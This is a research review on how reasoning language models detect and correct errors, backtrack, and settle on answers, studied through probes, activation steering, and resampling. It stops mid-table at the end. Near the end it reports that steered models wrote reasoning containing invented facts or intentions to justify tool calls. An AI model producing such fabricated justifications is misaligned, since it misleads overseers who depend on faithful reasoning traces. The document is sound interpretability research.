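Detecting an error is of limited use to a model that can't find the right answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for signs of both abilities. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions without writing any reasoning. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and had the model answer again. It detected about a third of its errors and endorsed the other 68%. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

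The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. The model processes that token before it reaches the request to check, so the hidden state there can't be a response to the request. The table gives the AUROC for two predictions about the wrong answers:

| Prediction | Model's stated confidence | Best combination of outward signs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
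| Whether the model will call its answer wrong | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer will be right | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

One of the outward signs, the probability the model had given its answer, did not on its own predict which wrong answers the model would detect (0.481). This is evidence against a simple version of the conflict account for factual questions, because a wrong answer chosen narrowly over the alternatives should have had a low probability and been easier to detect. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the model evaluates the answer again once it is complete, much as a person can recognise a name as wrong without being able to recall the right one.

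In Gemma, the probe predicted successful corrections only slightly better than the outward signs did. About a third of the changed answers were right, and the probe scored 0.614, which means it ranked a successful change above an unsuccessful one in about 61% of pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the outward signs.

Speakers who delay stopping until a correction is ready need some indication that it is ready. A model that did the same would need one too, so a signal of this kind would be useful to it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the signal mid-trace to trigger backtracking. This is still a hypothesis, because neither model they tested was writing a trace.

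### Predicting the next backtrack

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) identified each point in reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B where the model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average.

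The researchers prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal. If low confidence caused the model to keep checking, the rating should have been noticeably higher when it stopped. The correlation between confidence and stopping was only 0.15 across all traces and 0.22 within a trace. A perfect relationship would have given a little under 0.6, because each trace has many proposals and only one stop.

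However, the model's rating may be a poor measure of its internal confidence. Cheng and colleagues derived a direction in the hidden state from the same ratings, and steering along it changed the probability of a backtracking word much more than one would expect from the weak correlation.

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a 2026 workshop paper, predicted backtracking directly. Backtracks made up 3% to 10% of the chunks in its traces and tended to follow one another, like the bursts in Qwen3-8B's attempts at AIME. Features of the visible text identified backtracks with an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes on the hidden state did better, both at this and at predicting whether a backtrack would start in the next chunk.

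At a threshold that raised a false alarm on 5% of the other chunks, the probes caught up to 47% of the backtracks. If 50 of 1,000 chunks were followed by a backtrack, the best probe would catch about 24 of them and raise about 48 false alarms, so two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The real share of wrong warnings could be higher, because backtracks come in bursts and new bursts are rarer than individual backtracks.

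The study presents its results as evidence that backtracking reflects a distinct internal state. But that state need not involve detecting a mistake, because a probe trained to predict backtracks could just as easily pick up a habit of checking.

### Whether the internal change comes first

If an internal signal sets off a change of course, it should appear before the model expresses doubt in its text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for this order in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A probe used everything written so far to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, so it measured how settled the answer was, whether or not it was correct.

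In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on general-knowledge questions, the probe gave the same option at least 90% probability at every step. Backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts. The figures support a weaker claim, since the rate in the consistently confident traces was nearly half the rate in the others.

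The researchers then checked whether a reconsideration followed within ten paragraphs of a shift, which they defined as a 20% change in the leading option's probability from one paragraph to the next. For DeepSeek-R1 on the general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This is consistent with the internal change coming first.

The pattern did not hold for DeepSeek-R1 on harder science questions. GPT-OSS-120B showed the reverse pattern, with written reconsiderations tending to come before the shifts. Writing down the doubt may have changed that model's internal state. The results also changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues used a different window or threshold.

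Part of the problem may be that a shift is defined to include rises in confidence as well as falls. Ten paragraphs is also a long window for a signal that may appear at the token where the error occurs. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that models decide to change approach before they write the interrupting word, but this finding gives little indication of how much earlier. Measuring the silent delay would require a single trace with a known error, a signal that responds specifically to that error, and the exact token where doubt appears.

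### Reversals without text

Some models can change their answer before writing anything, and researchers can measure the whole reversal. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* examines Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Because the number of passes varied during training, the model's output layers can convert the state after any pass into answer probabilities.

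The researchers followed these probabilities over 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions. When asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Switches like this ended on the correct answer 52% of the time.

If the 34% accuracy advantage on questions with a reversal is relative, the model's final answer was correct on about 39% of the other questions (0.52 / 1.34). Reversals may have been more common on questions that were easier for the model, in which case the difference overstates how much they helped.

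Huginn's internal probabilities took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. When the researchers removed the correct option, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes. Reasoning models often commit to a guess when a question is missing a premise, but Huginn's internal probabilities still reflected the problem on the last pass.

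The paper describes the reversals as the ability "to be wrong, notice, and recover". The probabilities show one answer overtaking another, which could happen without any noticing. A quick association between starfish and fish might be outweighed by knowledge that takes more passes to retrieve, much as a second word can overtake the first in Burgess and Nozari's simulation of speech repair. This all happens before the model writes its next token, so the delay between noticing and changing, counted in tokens, would be zero.

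## Experiments that switch course changes on and off

Because a probe can't show what causes a backtrack, researchers also alter the model's hidden state while it writes and check whether it backtracks more or less often. They can then compare accuracy with and without the change, which helps show whether the backtracking was useful.

### Computing and applying a direction

Most of these experiments use a direction computed as before, by subtracting one average hidden state from another:

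v = mean(h, near backtracks) − mean(h, comparison text)

Researchers then steer at one layer with the usual formula, h′ = h + α·v, and the later layers work from the altered numbers.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers (in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the hidden state at each layer has 4,096). If the averages are (3, 1) near backtracks and (1, 1) elsewhere, v is (2, 0). For a token with the hidden state (2, 4), setting α to 0.5 gives (3, 4), and setting it to −0.5 gives (1, 4). The second number doesn't change because it is the same in both averages.

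Researchers can also delete whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction. If v̂ is v scaled to a length of 1, the formula is:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

In the example, v̂ is (1, 0), so (2, 4) becomes (0, 4).

If adding a direction makes a model backtrack, the direction can cause backtracking, but the model may normally backtrack for other reasons. If deleting the direction makes backtracking rarer, the model probably does normally rely on it.

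### A direction from a model that does not backtrack

The results can depend on where in the trace researchers take the averages. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) takes them at the token that sets off the reflection. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) also tried earlier positions. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B work through 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which the model backtracked. The direction worked best when they took the hidden states from about 13 to 8 tokens before such a sentence, at layer 10 of 32. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, they describe their final choice as a five-token window starting 12 tokens before the backtrack, which usually includes the beginning of the previous sentence.

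If the model pricing pencils had written "So 398 pencils would cost $19.90. Wait," the window would fall near the start of the first sentence. The model would then write the rest of that sentence with the relevant state already present. The experimenter who found the layer-20 error direction guessed that models delay a correction until the end of a sentence, and this timing fits that guess. But the best place to compute a direction isn't necessarily where the model decides to change course. Hidden states closer to "Wait" may contain more information about wording, which would make their average less useful for steering.

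Ward and colleagues also ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which the reasoning model was made, and computed a direction from its hidden states. This direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the reasoning model's, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. More surprisingly, both directions made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model therefore seems to represent something that the reasoning model later learned to respond to by backtracking.

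The researchers measured the effect by counting "wait" and "hmm" as a share of all words in the trace. They plotted its size as a curve and gave no single number, but it was clearly larger than with any of five controls, which included random noise and directions for other kinds of reasoning step. Random noise also produced some extra "waits".

The word count probably exaggerates the effect at high strengths. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracks without steering, but only 48% at the highest strength checked. When the researchers themselves read sentences that the word count had picked out, they judged about 83% to be backtracks.

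The layer-10 direction does not work simply by making "wait" more likely. When the researchers converted it directly into scores for output words, it did not favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did favour those words but were worse at producing backtracks. So the layer-10 direction seems to act on something earlier in the process, though the researchers don't know what. They tested whether it was uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

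The direction can't be the whole trigger for backtracking, because it was present throughout ordinary reasoning and some backtracks occurred without it. Adding it also triggered backtracking only at moderate strengths, and small additions had little effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model combines several cues. Their main experiments added the direction but didn't remove it, so they don't show how much the model normally depends on it.

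### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

Other researchers looked for several cues at once. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same reasoning model with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the hidden states of two related models as combinations of shared or separate features. Theirs had 32,768 features. They estimated how much each one contributed to the probability of "wait" just before the model wrote it:

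contribution = P(wait) − P(wait, with the feature set to 0)

Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.30. If removing a feature lowers that probability to 0.22, the feature contributes 0.08. If removing it raises the probability to 0.35, the feature contributes −0.05 because it was suppressing the word. Testing every feature at each of the 620 points in the data would have taken about 20 million runs of the model, so the researchers used an approximation that estimates all the contributions together. They kept the 50 features that promoted "wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

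Some features that suppress "wait" were active at natural stopping points. One responded to the full stop at the end of a reasoning trace and another to a final answer in maths. More of the suppressing features than the promoting ones seemed specific to the reasoning model, although Troitskii and colleagues warn that this classification is imperfect. When a model doesn't write "wait", some features may therefore have suppressed the word even if others were promoting it.

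The researchers then steered with each feature while the model looked for three primes that add up to 100. They started just before its first "wait" and let it write up to 200 tokens. Four features, three of them from the suppressing group, led to distinct behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the model wrote under steering |
|---|---|
| Starting again | It proposed going back to its original approach |
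| Recalling knowledge | It drifted to half-remembered facts and the week's news |
| Expressing uncertainty | It repeated "I don't know" many times |
| Concluding | It gave its answer and ended the trace; steering the other way made it look for more possibilities |

Many of the promoting features only produced strings such as "WaitWait". Steering against them made "wait" disappear.

These behaviours come from one prompt and very strong steering. The researchers scaled each addition to the size of the hidden state, so a strength of 1.5 meant adding a vector one and a half times as large as the hidden state. Drifting to the news looks more like a breakdown than a normal form of reasoning. The ending and restarting behaviours are more convincing, because they changed in opposite directions when the researchers reversed the steering.

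Troitskii and colleagues also tested accuracy on 100 competition maths problems, of which the model had originally solved 81. They steered only the first 100 tokens. With the three suppressing features, the model solved between 79 and 84 problems. With the promoting feature, it solved 61, and its solutions became 45% longer. Steering a model towards "wait" can therefore lower its accuracy, whereas adding the word after a planted error usually helped. But the model has little to reconsider at the start of a trace, and strong steering may have damaged its reasoning in other ways.

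### Low confidence as a trigger

If models backtrack because they judge that things are going badly, a direction for that judgement should affect backtracking even when it comes from a different task. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a guessing game to find a direction for this judgement in Qwen3-8B.

In the game, a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these conversations. For the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, the researchers averaged the hidden states after the point where the text met the rule and subtracted the average from before that point. If the rule was to include a dash, they compared the words after the dash with the words before it.

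Qwen3-8B's hidden states were lower along this direction in AIME traces that contained a backtracking phrase, and they dropped sharply just before the phrase. When Jiang and colleagues steered the model upwards along the direction, fewer traces contained a backtrack, and steering it downwards had the opposite effect. The direction came from text about dashes and metaphors, so it probably doesn't just represent a habit of writing "wait" in maths.

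Cheng and colleagues reached a similar result with the direction they had derived from confidence ratings. They applied it for a single token, just after the model proposed an answer. The table gives the change in the probability that its next word would be one such as "Wait" or "But":

| Model | Towards low confidence | Towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | +36 points | −22 points |
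| Qwen3-32B | +42 points | −22 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +40 points | −34 points |

They also computed a direction by comparing the last proposed answer in each trace with earlier ones. This direction changed the probability of a backtracking word about as much, but had far less effect on the model's stated confidence. We would expect this difference if confidence influences backtracking but backtracking has little influence on confidence.

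Changing the wording of the trace affected backtracking less than changing the hidden state. When the researchers replaced a proposed answer with a confidently worded version, the probability of a backtracking word fell by 6% in the DeepSeek model and rose by about 1% in the others. Steering the hidden state at full strength reduced that probability by 48% to 71%.

None of this shows that backtracks follow errors, because a model can lack confidence in a correct answer. A model can also stop while its confidence is still low. Cheng and colleagues saw some traces end with the model giving up, on the grounds that it had already spent a long time on the problem.

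### A model that interrupts itself

Steering can also cause the problem that a model has to notice. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards an unrelated subject. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, to explain how to calculate probabilities while they steered it with a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then, with the steering still on, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

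Such restarts were uncommon. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and about half of the restarts improved the response. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

The researchers tracked internal activity through 146 successful restarts. They had found 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether a response was paired with its own question or the wrong one. During the off-topic text, these features were on average 4.4 times as active as in responses that never needed a restart. Their activity began to fall as the restart approached and dropped to 2.1 times the normal level after it. A separate group of features, with labels such as "mistake" and "apologize", had low activity for most of the off-topic text. Their activity began to rise before the restart and peaked shortly after it began.

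The features linked to off-topic text were active while the model kept writing and were already declining when it stopped, so their switching on can't by itself explain exactly when the model restarted. The "mistake" features fit the timing better, but they may only reflect the apology the model was about to write.

The 26 features seem to contribute to restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues switched them off, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, while switching off other equally active features did not reduce restarts. But three-quarters of the restarts still happened, and about half of the 26 features were no more active in off-topic text than in relevant text, so it is hard to describe the group as a detector.

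A control experiment shows that the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. The researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses, placed them at the start of new responses and let the model continue with no steering at all:

| Condition | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the response |
|---|---|---|
| 500 characters of off-topic text, no steering | 7.0% | about 95% |
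| 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to trigger a restart. The comparison exaggerates the difference in frequency because the researchers chose questions with long off-topic responses, which excluded cases where the steered model had restarted early. But the rates without steering were roughly equal to or higher than the 7.4% in the main experiment. This corresponds to the outer route in speech, by which people notice an error in words they have already said.

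The restart rate rose as the off-topic text grew from 500 to 1,100 characters and then levelled off. At every length, more than 86% of responses continued without an explicit restart. Telling the steered model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. About half of the restarts still improved the response, so the instruction mainly made restarts more frequent.

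Once the model had restarted, its own text helped to keep it on the subject. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of what it wrote under steering in 447 cases. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an equally long relevant passage, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Earlier text can therefore keep a model on a new course as well as an old one, but this effect explains only about half of the improvement.

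### A proposed circuit

*Backtracking is Decorative* describes the whole process, from trigger to interrupting word, as a circuit with four parts, called the sensor, evaluator, gate and actuator. The evaluator tracks whether the reasoning is correct. The gate combines the outputs of the sensor and evaluator and determines whether the model changes approach. The actuator then produces the interrupting word. The study mapped this circuit in a single model and found that the sensor, evaluator and actuator were already present in the base model, while reinforcement learning added the gate.

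This would explain why a direction Ward and colleagues took from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model itself. The direction Jiang and colleagues found resembles the evaluator, and some of the features promoting "wait" could belong to the actuator. But these studies used different models and methods, and don't show that the components are the same.

The gate is harder to control than the directions in the other studies. The researchers could reproduce its effect only by changing the hidden state along many directions together, not just a few. The other results are still compatible with this, since steering along one direction may alter what enters or leaves the gate. The way the gate combines its inputs also varies between subjects, so a direction that encourages backtracking in maths may work differently elsewhere. The researchers' preregistered predictions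 correctly gave the sign of the gate in every subject they tested.

### Whether backtracking does any work

The study also found that removing the internal signal that drives changes of approach cut backtracking by about half without changing accuracy. This held across several model families, in maths and in other kinds of reasoning. The researchers conclude that backtracking is not how reinforcement learning makes models more accurate.

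*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) supports part of that conclusion. It examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed very rare in 17 of the cases. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, with "wait" appearing four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it.

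Part of that gain is misleading, because the base model handled the test's prompt format badly and could improve just by learning to use it. These models may also correct themselves without the usual phrases. Still, reinforcement learning can raise accuracy a great deal without producing the most familiar sign of backtracking.

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model uses "wait". OLMo-3 had learned the word from earlier training data. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to write "wait" and similar words in general, and made their appearance a better indicator of whether a step was sound or contained a planted error. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* analyses a simplified path-finding task mathematically and shows that reinforcement learning teaches the model to backtrack, which the task requires and the base model cannot do. This proves that reinforcement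 learning can teach backtracking, but not that such learning accounts for the accuracy of real models.

The larger problem with calling backtracking decorative is that the intervention removed only half of it. A long trace may offer several chances to correct the same error. If a model has four chances, each sufficient on its own, and the intervention blocks each one independently with a probability of one half, at least one remains in 15 of 16 traces (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94). Halving the number of backtracks would then lower accuracy only slightly, even if every correct answer depended on one.

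Accuracy can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose an intervention prevents 500 backtracks, of which 40 would have corrected a wrong answer and 40 would have made a right answer wrong. Accuracy doesn't change, although the intervention changes whether 80 answers are correct.

Something similar may have happened in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), which used a penalty to make words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely. Accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. But failures due to excessive reflection or running out of space fell from 86% to 37%. If these are shares of all failures, other kinds rose from 14% to 63%. In that case, either the penalty made some attempts succeed and others fail, or the same attempts failed for a different reason.

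Whether backtracking helps depends on the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of direct solutions and traces with backtracking. Changing one of the first tokens, for example from "Okay" to "Let", could change the response's reasoning style, length and accuracy. Backtracking hurt on factual questions and helped on arithmetic with altered rules, and the style the models used by default was often wrong for the task.

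*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found equally large differences when it added "Wait, let me verify each step" after a first attempt. Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on logical deduction puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65% on another logic test. Each figure comes from only 40 questions. Some of the other gains are also suspicious. Llama began at 0% on multiple-choice science questions, well below what guessing should give, and may not have stated its answers in a usable form until the extra pass.

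Difficult problems are a better test because a model is more likely to need a correction. Cheng and colleagues steered their models gently towards confidence from the first token. Responses became 8% to 20% shorter on average, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began after 5,000 tokens instead, accuracy was 79.2%. They suggest that confidence does more damage early on because early steps have more influence on the rest of the solution. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, the largest of these differences is only six answers. The delay did not help the DeepSeek model, whose accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with immediate steering and to 58.3% with delayed steering.

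*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering models towards reflection raised their accuracy, while steering them against it lowered accuracy by more. Steering against reflection also encouraged models to stop early, so they may have lost useful reasoning as well as the checks.

"Decorative" is probably a fair description of the many rechecks that only confirm a result, but it fits explicit corrections much less well. In the traces that *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analysed, 64% of the steps that the model corrected after a local check were right before the correction, and 84% were right afterwards. The corrected versions contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the originals.

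## Tests of how firmly a model keeps to its line of reasoning

A model that builds on a wrong step may be following the text it has written, or it may have been heading for the same wrong answer before it wrote anything. Steering can't easily separate these cases, because it changes the model's computation. Researchers can instead test, without steering, how firmly the model holds an answer at different points in a trace.

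### Forced answers and resampling

A researcher can force an answer by stopping the trace at a chosen point, closing the reasoning and making the model answer immediately. Forcing answers at several points shows when the answer changes. Resampling from the same points shows how likely the model is to end on the forced answer if it keeps reasoning.

In this invented example, the model pricing pencils again writes 398 for 17 × 24 at token 120, which leads to $19.90 instead of $20.40. The researcher forces one answer at each cut and generates 20 continuations:

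| Where the trace is cut | Forced answer | Continuations ending on $19.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | $20.40 | 1 of 20 |
| Token 130, after the slip | $19.90 | 11 of 20 |
| Token 200, after the stated doubt | $19.90 | 5 of 20 |
| Token 320, after "Let me redo the multiplication" | $19.90 | 1 of 20 |

The model's forced answer is $19.90 from the slip onwards, but the continuations show that it becomes less likely to end on $19.90 long before the forced answer changes. The first row gives a baseline for measuring the slip's effect. Only 5% of fresh attempts end on $19.90, compared with 55% (11 of 20) of continuations after the slip. This difference of 50 percentage points is a measure of momentum.

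Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, use both methods to ask whether a model should stop or go on. They call the chance that the forced answer is correct the commitment, and the chance that the model will end on a correct answer if it continues the verdict. The expected gain from stopping is the difference:

gain from stopping = commitment − verdict

Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer, but if the model is made to answer now, it is right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping now raises accuracy by 25 points in the first case and lowers it by 25 in the second. A probe that predicts only whether a trace will end correctly gives both the same score, so it can't detect that a model is about to lose a right answer. Tracking the score over time doesn't help either, because a perfect forecast already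 includes the expected effect of further reasoning, and its revisions average zero whether that reasoning helps or harms.

### Traces that reach the right answer and lose it

Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generate eight reasoning traces for each of 367 MATH-500 problems. Every 512 tokens, they forced an answer from a copy of the trace so that the original could continue undisturbed. In 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%), the model gave a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens but a wrong final answer. The rate was between 1.9% and 3.4% in five other small reasoning models.

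Zhou and colleagues tested how secure the right answers were by taking 379 traces with a correct forced answer, going back to the first point where it appeared in each, and generating four new continuations. At 348 of these restart points, all four kept the answer. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few of the restart points accounted for most of the fall. At the 12 where the original trace had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% at the others. In those 12 cases, the model was already prone to losing the right answer when it first appeared, so later bad luck alone doesn't explain the original errors.

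A LessWrong post, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, reports a much higher rate for Gemma 4-12b-it. The model reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one for 14.9% of 1,198 multiple-choice questions, and for 28.8% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The author worries that many of these right answers were lucky guesses. This is reasonable, because a model that picked at random among four options at nine checkpoints would pick the right one at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.75⁹). Most MATH-500 problems have no options to guess from, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies.

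When the author reran the affected questions from the beginning, the model lost the right answer again on 46.8% of them, far more often than on comparison questions. But this might only mean that the questions are hard and the model keeps guessing. A commenter suggested continuing from the checkpoint instead, as Zhou and colleagues did. The author replied that a model continuing from the checkpoint would also abandon a lucky guess, so the result would still be ambiguous.

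That objection applies to the 12 insecure points in the MATH-500 study too. Forcing the answer many times at the same point, with random sampling, could address it. The answer should vary between attempts if the model is guessing and stay the same if the model has worked it out. The post contains something close to this test. In about a quarter of the original cases, the model gave the answer a probability above 0.9 on the rerun and then lost it again, which is hard to explain as random guessing.

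Rates of this kind also depend on how often researchers force an answer. In a set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found five lost answers when they forced one every 512 tokens and seven when they forced one every 256. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an audit of methods that cut reasoning short, found that models differ a lot in how well they keep a correct answer. Even so, more of those methods' failures came from stopping too soon than from continuing until a correct answer was lost for good.

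### What a false correction does

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model change correct answers to wrong ones. At 90 of the points where its answer was correct, they inserted a sentence, written as if the model had produced it, that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer.

| | Forced answer straight after the insertion | Answer after further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
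| Correct | 32.2% | 93.6% |
| The inserted wrong answer | 64.4% | 5.0% |

Without the insertion, continuations from the same points were correct 94.4% of the time, so the false correction had almost no effect on final accuracy. It did make the forced answers misleading, because a model that has to answer immediately tends to repeat the last answer in the text, even if it would have rejected that answer a few paragraphs later.

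The model may have recovered by checking the claim, or it may have returned to its earlier reasoning because much more text supported it. The earlier correct work was still in the trace, and the inserted sentence contained no calculation. When Wu and colleagues inserted true corrections into traces, models often questioned those too and went back to the original problem, so a tendency to return to earlier text could explain both results. A direct test would be to insert the same kind of sentence where the model has a wrong answer, but with the right answer in it. If the model was checking claims, it should accept many more true corrections than false ones.

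### When the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They recorded the model's confidence p in each forced answer and looked for the sentence i with the largest rise:

rise at sentence i = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence at which confidence rises most. If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence rises by 0.65. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled in one step. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems. Sentences beginning with "wait" or "but" remained common after the boundary, although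 the answer rarely changed.

To test whether the text after the boundary affected the answer, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces and forced a final answer. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases.

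Their conclusion that the later text has little or no influence is slightly too strong. In the first condition the model could still use the intact early reasoning, while in the second it had no intact reasoning to use. They also excluded traces in which reasoning added little confidence, or in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The false corrections also show that a stable forced answer is weaker evidence of commitment than stable continuations.

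*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) used puzzles with several correct solutions, so correctness can't explain why a model prefers one of them. Hou and Tang cut traces at every tenth of their length, generated 16 continuations from each cut and counted how many ended on the original solution. For the typical OLMo-3.1-32B trace, this share reached 90% after half of the trace on puzzles with four solutions and after 70% of the trace on puzzles with six. For gpt-oss-20b, it reached 90% after 80% of the trace on both. The models therefore committed to a solution gradually, but with a jump around the first point where they tried out a value, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". The share rose there by 11 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model.

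A model can also settle on a wrong answer late in its reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked which answer option was leading as Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the final wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the midpoint of the reasoning, and in the rest it did so later.

### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

If some failures begin with an early commitment, the opening of a trace may predict them better than the whole trace does. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tested this using only the probabilities of the written tokens. They measured how uncertain a model was over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and trained a classifier to predict a wrong answer from each stretch. They scored the classifier with a measure similar to AUROC but better suited to rare failures, and compared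 each stretch with the full trace:

Δ(T) = score from the first T tokens − score from the full trace

Suppose the first 512 tokens give a score of 0.60 and the full trace gives 0.57. Δ is then 0.03, and if no other stretch scores higher, 512 is the commitment point. Thoria and colleagues call this pattern committed failure. If the full trace always predicts best, they call the pattern persistent uncertainty, meaning the model never settles on one path.

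The researchers classified 23 combinations of model and problem set, with models ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeling 14 as committed failure and nine as persistent uncertainty. They report that 20 of the 23 fit their predictions, including all 14 committed cases. But a combination counted as committed only if an early part of the trace had done better than the full trace, so those 14 were almost certain to fit. Of the other nine, six fit the predictions and three were too close to zero to tell.

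The effect is also small. The average advantage of the early stretch was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for most of the 14 it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The labels describe a model's failures on a whole set of problems, not single traces, and the commitment point can only fall on one of six lengths. The two kinds of failure are plausible, but Thoria and colleagues would need to resample from the 512-token point to show that a model is locked in after it.

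### Decisions that can be read before the reasoning starts

For some simple choices, a probe can predict the outcome before the model has written any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests and a set of software tools, and trained probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It dipped about 5% of the way through the trace, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

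This doesn't have to mean the model had already decided. If someone asks for the weather and the model has a weather tool, almost anyone could predict the call from the request alone, and the probe may be using the same information. A stricter test would use borderline requests that the model sometimes answers with a tool and sometimes without.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then computed a steering direction from the hidden states before the reasoning began. Adding or subtracting it reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, according to their summary, while a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play songs, while the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In most cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call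 a tool on one benchmark, two AI judges agreed that the trace contained invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

Such traces show that a model can write a justification for a choice that came from elsewhere. They don't show that the choice was fixed at the start, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning. Steering also worked better when there was more reasoning to act on. At the highest strength, it made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning mode on and 29% with it off.

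### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why models keep to a line. They can all be true at once, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
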